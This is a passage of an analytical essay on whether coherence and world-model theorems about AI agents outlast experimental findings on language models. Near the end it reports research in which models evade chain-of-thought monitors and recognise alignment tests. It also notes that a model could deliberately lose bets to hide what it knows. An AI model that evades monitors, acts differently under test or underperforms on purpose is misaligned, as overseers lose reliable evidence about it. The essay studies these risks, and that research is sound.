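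Their theorem also lets the agent do badly at some tasks. Let n be the maximum number of steps in a task, ζ the amount by which the agent's chance of success may fall short of the best possible, and δ the greatest chance that it falls further short on any given task. For each action covered, the error in the recovered probability has a typical size of

φ = ½ · √( (1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ)) )

and the chance that it exceeds φ by ε or more is at most

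ρ^(nε) / (1 − ρ), where ρ = 2√(δ(1 − δ))

Suppose tasks have up to 100 steps, and the agent's chance of success is within 10 percentage points of the best possible on at least 95% of them. Then φ is about 0.055, and the chance of an error above 0.105 is at most 3%.

The proof assumes that failing at one task makes the agent no more likely to fail at another. This is unrealistic, because a drone that misjudges the wind over the hospital roof will probably fail at every task that involves landing there. The drone could fail rarely overall and still have a badly wrong model of that roof. Lu and colleagues raise a similar objection, that real agents have uneven abilities.

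Khetarpal and colleagues also used a language model to simulate a robot arm that rearranges blocks. A planner tried out actions in the simulation before choosing one. When it considered every possible action, it found no successful plan for three blocks within its limit of four simulations. It needed an average of 2.75 simulations when the language model first narrowed the options to actions that should work, such as moving a block with nothing on top of it. These results, from only four runs, show that a partial model can make planning easier. They do not test the theorem, because the researchers did not recover a model from a competent agent's choices.

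### Language models as simulators

A more direct test is to have a language model simulate the environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* distinguishes a policy, which chooses actions, from a forward dynamics model, which predicts their effects. Developers train language-model agents mainly as policies, so an agent that succeeds at tasks may not be equally good at simulation.

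The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes an early test on text games, from 2024, in which even the strongest models were unreliable, especially at arithmetic and at changes the player had not caused.

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models complete tasks in an environment with how well they simulate it. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, GPT-5 completed 91% of the tasks but predicted the game's exact next response only 35% of the time. GPT-4o-mini completed 8% of the tasks but predicted the response 45% of the time. After three examples, GPT-5's prediction accuracy rose to 67% and GPT-4o-mini's to 64%, so much of GPT-5's initial failure was probably due to unfamiliarity with the required wording. Fine-tuning on the game's responses brought two much smaller models above 99%. When GPT-5 attempted tasks in a simulation run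 by one of these smaller models and the researchers replayed its actions in the real game, the actions succeeded 87% of the time.

The theorem about general agents concerns what a policy's choices reveal, not what a model writes when asked to simulate, so GPT-5's 35% result does not contradict it. An irrelevant remark can change the probabilities a language model states, so asking a model directly is an imperfect way to find out what information it has. The chores are also easier than the goals in the theorem, because an agent looking for a spoon can try one drawer after another.

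*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on simulated business software. Each prompt contained the current data, the requested operation and the program code that would carry it out, so the models did not have to discover any rules. They had to predict the response and every change to the data.

When nothing should change, all seven models were right at least 99% of the time. When something should change, they got the resulting data exactly right in only 10% to 23% of cases, or 19% to 25% with reasoning turned on. On a larger set of examples, accuracy was 53% to 81% for one change, 22% to 39% for two, and 1% to 6% for five.

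Some of these failures result from the test's design. Certain operations record the time at which they run, which the prompt does not include, so no model could match the result exactly. Operations with many changes may be more likely to include such a value. Other failures were real prediction errors. In one example, the program should have accepted three wildlife sightings, but three models predicted that it would reject them for having invalid latitudes, even though the latitudes, such as 38.75, were valid. Another model predicted that the program would reject them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart.

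These errors count against any claim that language models in general can predict the effects of actions, even when given the rules. The theorem does not cover them, however, because nobody had shown that the models could reliably achieve varied, many-step goals in the same software. If they could, their choices would have to contain accurate information about how the software responds, and the errors would come from how the models express that information.

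The Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a more forgiving measure. Another language model compares each prediction with the real environment's response and scores it for accuracy, consistency, format and similar qualities, while details such as timestamps only have to be plausible. Over 2,170 examples from seven kinds of environment, GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.6, and the team's own model, trained specifically to simulate environments, scored 58.7. The best scores were about 70 for software tools but only 38 for web searches, where accurate prediction requires knowledge of what is on the web. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores do not show the best that language models could do by late 2026.

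*Qwen-AgentWorld* cites Richens and colleagues' theorem as a reason to train agents to predict their environments. This training raised their score by 11.3 points on Claw-Eval, a test whose environments were absent from the prediction training. Better prediction seems to help agents, although they had already learned to complete many tasks without being trained specifically to predict.

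## Whether architecture-independent arguments outlast experimental findings

Newer systems have already replaced most of the language models in these experiments. Li, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a simulator in 2025, and their result may not hold for the models of late 2026. Richens and colleagues published their theorem about general agents in the same year, and it will still be true even if engineers abandon transformers. This is a strong reason for anyone preparing for future AI to value theorems.

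The proof of a theorem is permanent, but a prediction about a real system also needs a correct reading of the proof and a premise connecting the theorem to that system, and either can be wrong. So far, predictions drawn from theorems have not clearly lasted better than predictions drawn from well-chosen measurements.

### How the cases compare

| Argument | What the proof establishes | Prediction people drew | Bridging premise | Evidence from language models | Time until a published correction |
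|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money pumps | An agent with cyclic preferences would, in some possible situation, pay for what it could have kept for free | Capable AI will have no cycles | Training includes such trades and penalises the losses | Few cycles among very different outcomes; no tests with a series of trades | No clear misreading |
| Expected utility and dominance | For agents without preference gaps, undominated policies maximise expected utility | Capable AI will maximise expected utility | Capable AI has no preference gaps | Forced choices cannot reveal gaps | About 16 years (2007–2023) |
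| Coherence and goals | Consistent choices fit some utility function | Capable AI will pursue goals and protect itself | The utilities are simple and concern outcomes | Pretraining alone gave no stable goals; later training produced agents that pursue assigned tasks | About 11 years (2007–2018) |
| Dutch books | Inconsistent probabilities allow a guaranteed loss | Capable AI will have consistent probabilities | One party bears all the losses, or training scores the answers together | More consistent within a conversation than between conversations | No clear misreading |
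| Good regulator | The simplest optimal regulators respond to each state with one fixed action | Anything that controls its surroundings must model them | Tasks vary, and the system must store information for them | Broad knowledge fits the repaired theorem | About 50 years (1970–2021) |
| General agents | Choices that achieve enough multi-step goals reveal the environment's probabilities | Capable agents learn world models and plan with them | The agent succeeds often enough at every such goal | Nobody has shown that they meet the premise | None needed, since the paper says that agents may not plan with the model |
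| Memory | Low average regret limits how often memory can merge histories that call for opposite confident bets | Capable agents will have modular memories and similar representations | The tests demand those distinctions, and agents store nothing extra | Networks agree more on broad categories than on details | Too recent to judge (2026) |

The dates in the last column are approximate, because some readers probably had doubts before anyone published them. In 2019, Wentworth described agents that have preference gaps but avoid money pumps, four years before Thornley attacked the usual reading of the theorems. Even so, the claim in Conant and Ashby's title went without a clear correction for about half a century.

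The errors all took so long to find because they were in the ordinary words used to describe the mathematics. A reader who checked every line of Conant and Ashby's proof would have found little wrong with it. No experiment could have exposed the problem either, because by their definition even a thermostat with a dead battery can contain a model.

Researchers challenge experimental claims about AI much faster than they challenge architecture-independent arguments. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. It is the average of −log p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave each actual next word.

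In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. Extending the earlier trend for another ten months would have predicted a fall of 0.018, whereas the new rate gives 0.13.

Objections followed within days. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that public information explains most of the break, because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then put two years of research into one model in about March 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reported that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that the sample was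 small. In less than two weeks, by 4 December, Anthropic had published a loss curve of its own. None of this settles why the trend broke.

Some corrections take longer. Gröger and colleagues published their correction for network size in 2026, two years after The Platonic Representation Hypothesis appeared. The speed also depends on how many people study the field. Far more people now study frontier AI than studied cybernetics in 1970, and critics found limits to the 2025 theorem about world models within about a year. Some of the contrast in the table therefore reflects when the work was published rather than whether it was a proof or an experiment.

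### The case for results that survive a change of design

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord gave a general reason to distrust early work. He argued that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. He imagined someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer and may then find that a different part of AI mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. In either case she would have achieved more by waiting, though she could not have known that when she started.

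In a survey at the time, the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. With that much time left, Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He made exceptions for work that changes a field's direction, builds lasting skills or brings in more people. He also made one for research with many stages that must happen in order, though he was least certain about it.

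Ord's objection, which wasn't about theorems, doesn't seem to apply to a result that holds for every design, because such a result can't turn out to be about the wrong one. DragonGod, the LessWrong user who compared selection theorems to the lower bound on sorting, expected them to keep applying whatever new architectures or training methods appeared. He also hoped they would become more reliable as AI improved, because they describe what optimisation produces in the limit. Similarly, it is often easier to prove how two algorithms compare on ever longer lists than to predict their speeds on a list of 50 names, because those speeds depend on the hardware and the code.

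Wentworth gives a similar reason in Daniel Filan's interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. He studies ideal agents because he expects real ones to approach them. A human is closer to the ideal than a bacterium is, and both are much closer than a rock.

However, a limit is a good guide only to systems near it, and these theorems rarely show how near a given system is. Ord's objection also applies to theorists, who can choose the wrong formalism as easily as an experimenter can choose the wrong network. Omohundro's 2007 bridging premise concerned machines that inspect and rewrite themselves. Today's language models came instead from gradient descent on text and tasks, so his premise explains little of the consistency researchers have since measured in them.

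Durability also has to be weighed against content. Suppose a detailed finding about today's networks would be worth 10 units to safety researchers if future AI resembles those networks, and a theorem would be worth 3 units if its bridging premise holds. If the chance of resemblance is 20% and the premise has a 50% chance of holding, the finding is worth 2 units on average and the theorem 1.5, even though the theorem is much more likely to be useful. If the chance of resemblance is only 10%, the finding is worth 1 unit on average, less than the theorem. *Broad Timelines*, a later essay by Ord, argues that nobody has enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, and that this should affect the whole portfolio of work. That is a reason to do some work of both kinds.

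### What generality costs

Soon after Wentworth proposed his programme, Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, analysed how selection theorems produce knowledge and where they can go wrong. He distinguished a selection mechanism, such as natural selection or gradient descent, from a selection criterion, such as not being open to a Dutch book. Most existing theorems use a criterion. Theorists tend to work backwards from the property they want, looking for a criterion that only systems with that property can meet. We then learn which criterion would select for the property, but not what gradient descent will produce. Shimi also saw a risk of building the conclusion into the criterion, as Nayebi's predictive tests nearly do.

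Shimi noticed a similar trade-off in the choice of environments. A theorist wants a wide range, so that every weakness in an agent puts it at a disadvantage in at least one environment. But the wider the range, the less likely a real system is to have faced all of it. Each of Gustafsson's money pumps needs only one possible situation, so they are easy to construct, but we can learn little from them about training.

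The other drawback is that existing theorems constrain what a system does or what information it holds, but place few constraints on how its parts are organised. Safety researchers would prefer theorems about structure, such as one showing that a system has a separate world model they could locate and inspect. Shimi argued that a theorem of that kind can only be probabilistic, because some ad hoc system, such as a huge lookup table, will always behave just as well without the structure. The theorem would have to show that most systems favoured by a given training process have the structure. Researchers could then test this by training many networks and counting the exceptions. The most informative selection theorems would therefore depend on particular training methods and on experiments, and would lose some of the permanence that made theorems attractive.

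Wentworth (2021), in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, made a start on this. He expected the most important future theorems to be about optima that are broad, meaning that small changes to the system cost little performance, because gradient descent and natural selection find these more easily. He offered several informal arguments that broad optima should be modular. One of them contains a mistake. Suppose that changing two settings of a network by x and y lowers its performance by

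x² + y² + 2cxy

where c lies between −1 and 1 and measures how strongly the settings interact. Wentworth measured breadth by the determinant of the second derivatives, which here is 4(1 − c²), and concluded that the optimum is broadest when the settings do not interact. But a larger determinant means a narrower peak. The area in which performance falls by less than ε is πε/√(1 − c²), which is smallest when c is 0 and about 2.3 times as large when c is 0.9. His conclusion does hold if breadth means the loss in the worst direction, which is 1.9 times as large when c is 0.9. He called these arguments hand-wavy, and the mistake does not affect the others, but it shows how easily the step from a formula to a general claim can go wrong.

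### Whether the theorems should assume an agent

DragonGod, who doubted that "agent" is the right category, proposed studying optimisation processes and whatever they produce, because the first AI systems as capable as humans might come mostly from self-supervised training. One kind of theorem would derive the properties of systems that do well on a given objective. Another would work back from a system's properties to its objective.

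There is already one result of the first kind, and it concerns belief states. Any system that predicts the drone's delivery log as well as possible must track the chance of fog, even if it has no preferences. But a theorem about predictors doesn't establish anything about goals, which motivated most of the interest in coherence. DragonGod's objection is also weaker than it was when language models only predicted text, because developers now train them to complete tasks.

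Wentworth and Rohin Shah disagreed less on this than their reputations suggest. Shah had argued that coherence does not imply goals, but he wrote that he did not oppose selection theorems and found it plausible that they would give a better picture of agency. He said they need a further assumption, such as a resource that the agent values only as a means of getting other things. Wentworth had his own doubts about the existing theorems' assumptions, and in the interview with Filan he warned that a theorem built on the wrong concept will need a lot of assumptions and prove little.

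Bridging premises go out of date faster than concepts because they describe how people develop AI at a particular time. Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection among AI systems will give them drives for self-preservation and dominance. *The Selfish Machine* replies that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more, and compares AI development to domestication. Breeders can select animals for docility, a trait of little use in the wild. This weakens the premise that competition favours self-protective systems, but only while people do the selecting. If AI systems come to design their successors with little supervision, the comparison to domestication will also be out of date.

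Training data can change as much as network design does. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on combinations of data and methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes, which include the network's design and optimiser, reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The models were small and tested mainly on multiple-choice questions, and the study measured efficiency rather than behaviour. Still, the results suggest that a premise about training data could become false while everybody still uses transformers.

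### Findings that carried over to new systems

Loss has remained useful even though the rate at which OpenAI's loss fell did not last. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that Anthropic can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that it has held up while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Reinforcement learning exposed a limit to the relationship between loss and capability. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. The finding carried over to later pretrained models but not to the additional training developers give them.

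METR's time horizons show a similar pattern. The horizon has continued to grow exponentially, but *METR Time Horizons* reports that the doubling time fell from 7 months to about 3.5 for models released since 2024. Over 28 months, a one-hour horizon would grow to 16 hours at the old rate and about 256 hours at the new one, so a forecaster who knew only that growth was exponential could still have been badly wrong.

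It is also unclear how far the trend extends beyond METR's tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. In METR's November 2026 update, models did worse on tasks that need judgment than on coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

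Sometimes a trend continues because new training methods were not aimed at it. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, examines four measures of capability around the time that reasoning models appeared. Progress sped up on three of them, but a single straight line still fitted the results on the fourth, a programming test called WeirdML V2. Models get only five attempts at that test and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

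A safety finding has also carried over between developers. Google DeepMind reported that models find it hard to hide misbehaviour from a monitor that reads their written reasoning. METR's *Notes* lists a partial replication from August 2025 in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all struggled to evade such monitors. The replication is better evidence of generality than another test on a Google model would have been, but the finding may not last. Later entries in *Notes* report that small models can learn to evade larger monitors, and that a little fine-tuning raised models' ability to control their written reasoning from 2.9% to 8.8% on unfamiliar tasks.

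These cases are too few to establish a rule, but relationships and the general shapes of trends lasted longer than exact rates. We should expect findings about one network's internals to be even less durable. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with planets, changing how many past positions a transformer could see was enough to change the method it learned.

Experimental findings can be misread as well. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* discusses a doubling in the rate at which Anthropic's models improved in late 2025, which many people attributed to AI helping with AI research. OpenAI's models had shown a similar doubling in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. Both could be the one-off effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, which would have reached Anthropic later. If so, the lasting finding is about a training method, and it would be a mistake to infer from the doubling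 that the rate will keep increasing.

### Lasting memory, continual learning and many copies

Future systems may differ from today's chatbots in ways that affect the theorems' assumptions, even though the proofs do not mention design. For example, an assistant that remembered every conversation could follow Thornley's rule and refuse anything worse than an offer it had turned down months earlier. An agent with preference gaps would then be less likely to accept a losing series of swaps, so memory weakens the argument for complete preferences.

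The same memory strengthens the argument for consistent probabilities. A Dutch book argument assumes that one agent makes all the bets, and an assistant that can look up its old forecasts is closer to being one agent than a model that starts afresh each time. If the assistant keeps short notes instead of full transcripts, it also more closely fits the conditions of Wentworth's repaired good regulator theorem, in which information arrives early and storage is limited.

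Under continual learning, a system keeps changing after its release. It would meet real traders while it could still learn from its losses, so it could lose the inconsistencies that people actually exploit. This brings one bridging premise closer to the truth. But continual learning also weakens the assumption in money pump arguments that preferences stay fixed between trades. Suppose an agent owns a kayak, prefers a horse on Monday and prefers the kayak again on Tuesday. It could pay $1 for each swap and end up with the same kayak and $2 less, without ever having cyclic preferences.

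A system that learns continually has less need to know causes in advance. The 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt assumes that an agent performs well in a changed environment without practising there. A doctor who can spend a month learning on a new ward doesn't have to work out beforehand how a treatment will affect the patients there.

With many cooperating copies, the main question is whether to treat the group as one agent. Financial markets are a reason for caution about doing so. Wentworth found a result in economics showing that even an ideal market need not have a utility function. He told Filan that the coherence theorems had seemed to imply that a market must have one, because markets are extremely hard to exploit. But the theorems assume that an agent's preferences don't depend on how it reached its present position, and a market's do.

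Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 shares each of Apple and Google, and later hold 150 of each. The shares might end up trading at two for one or at one for one, depending on which traders became rich along the way. If the trades favoured people who like Apple, those people now have more influence on its price.

A thousand copies of a language model with separate budgets and different assignments could behave like such a market. Path independence would then be a less accurate assumption for the group than for any single copy. If the copies shared one budget and one objective, wealth would not shift between them, and treating them as a single agent would be more reasonable. One owner would also bear the losses from every inconsistency between them, so the premise of the Dutch book argument would fit them better. Running many copies of a model can therefore make coherence more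 or less likely, depending on how their owner divides the money and the work.

### Methods that need only queries

Some methods have a theorem's generality but, like experiments, produce facts about a particular system. Researchers can use them on any design because they need only the system's answers or choices. Examples include Richens and colleagues' procedure for recovering transition probabilities and Andrews and Sarkar's calculation of the guaranteed profit against a forecaster.

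Wentworth's example is the stock market. A call option with a strike price of $100 pays the amount by which a share exceeds $100 on a certain date. Suppose share prices are in whole dollars. Someone who buys one option at $100 and one at $102, and sells two at $101, will receive $1 if the share ends at $101 and nothing otherwise. If this combination costs 10 cents, the implied probability of that price is about 10%, leaving aside interest and any premium for risk. The calculation doesn't require knowledge of who the traders are or how they think, and the market doesn't need to have a utility function.

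Such methods should stay useful longer than the results they produce. The guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B will matter little once nobody uses that model, but researchers can repeat the calculation on its successors. They can also use the new models' answers to check whether a premise that a theorem assumes still holds.

The main threat to these methods is that systems may behave differently when they recognise a test. In November 2026, METR researchers used AI agents to examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model's choices between artificial bets may therefore be a poor guide to how it acts outside tests.

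A model that knows it is being tested can distort findings about its goals more easily than findings about its knowledge. It can easily give answers that suggest harmless preferences, but it cannot reliably win bets about an environment without having information about it. It can lose those bets on purpose, though, so a poor score could mean either that the model lacks the information or that it is hiding it.
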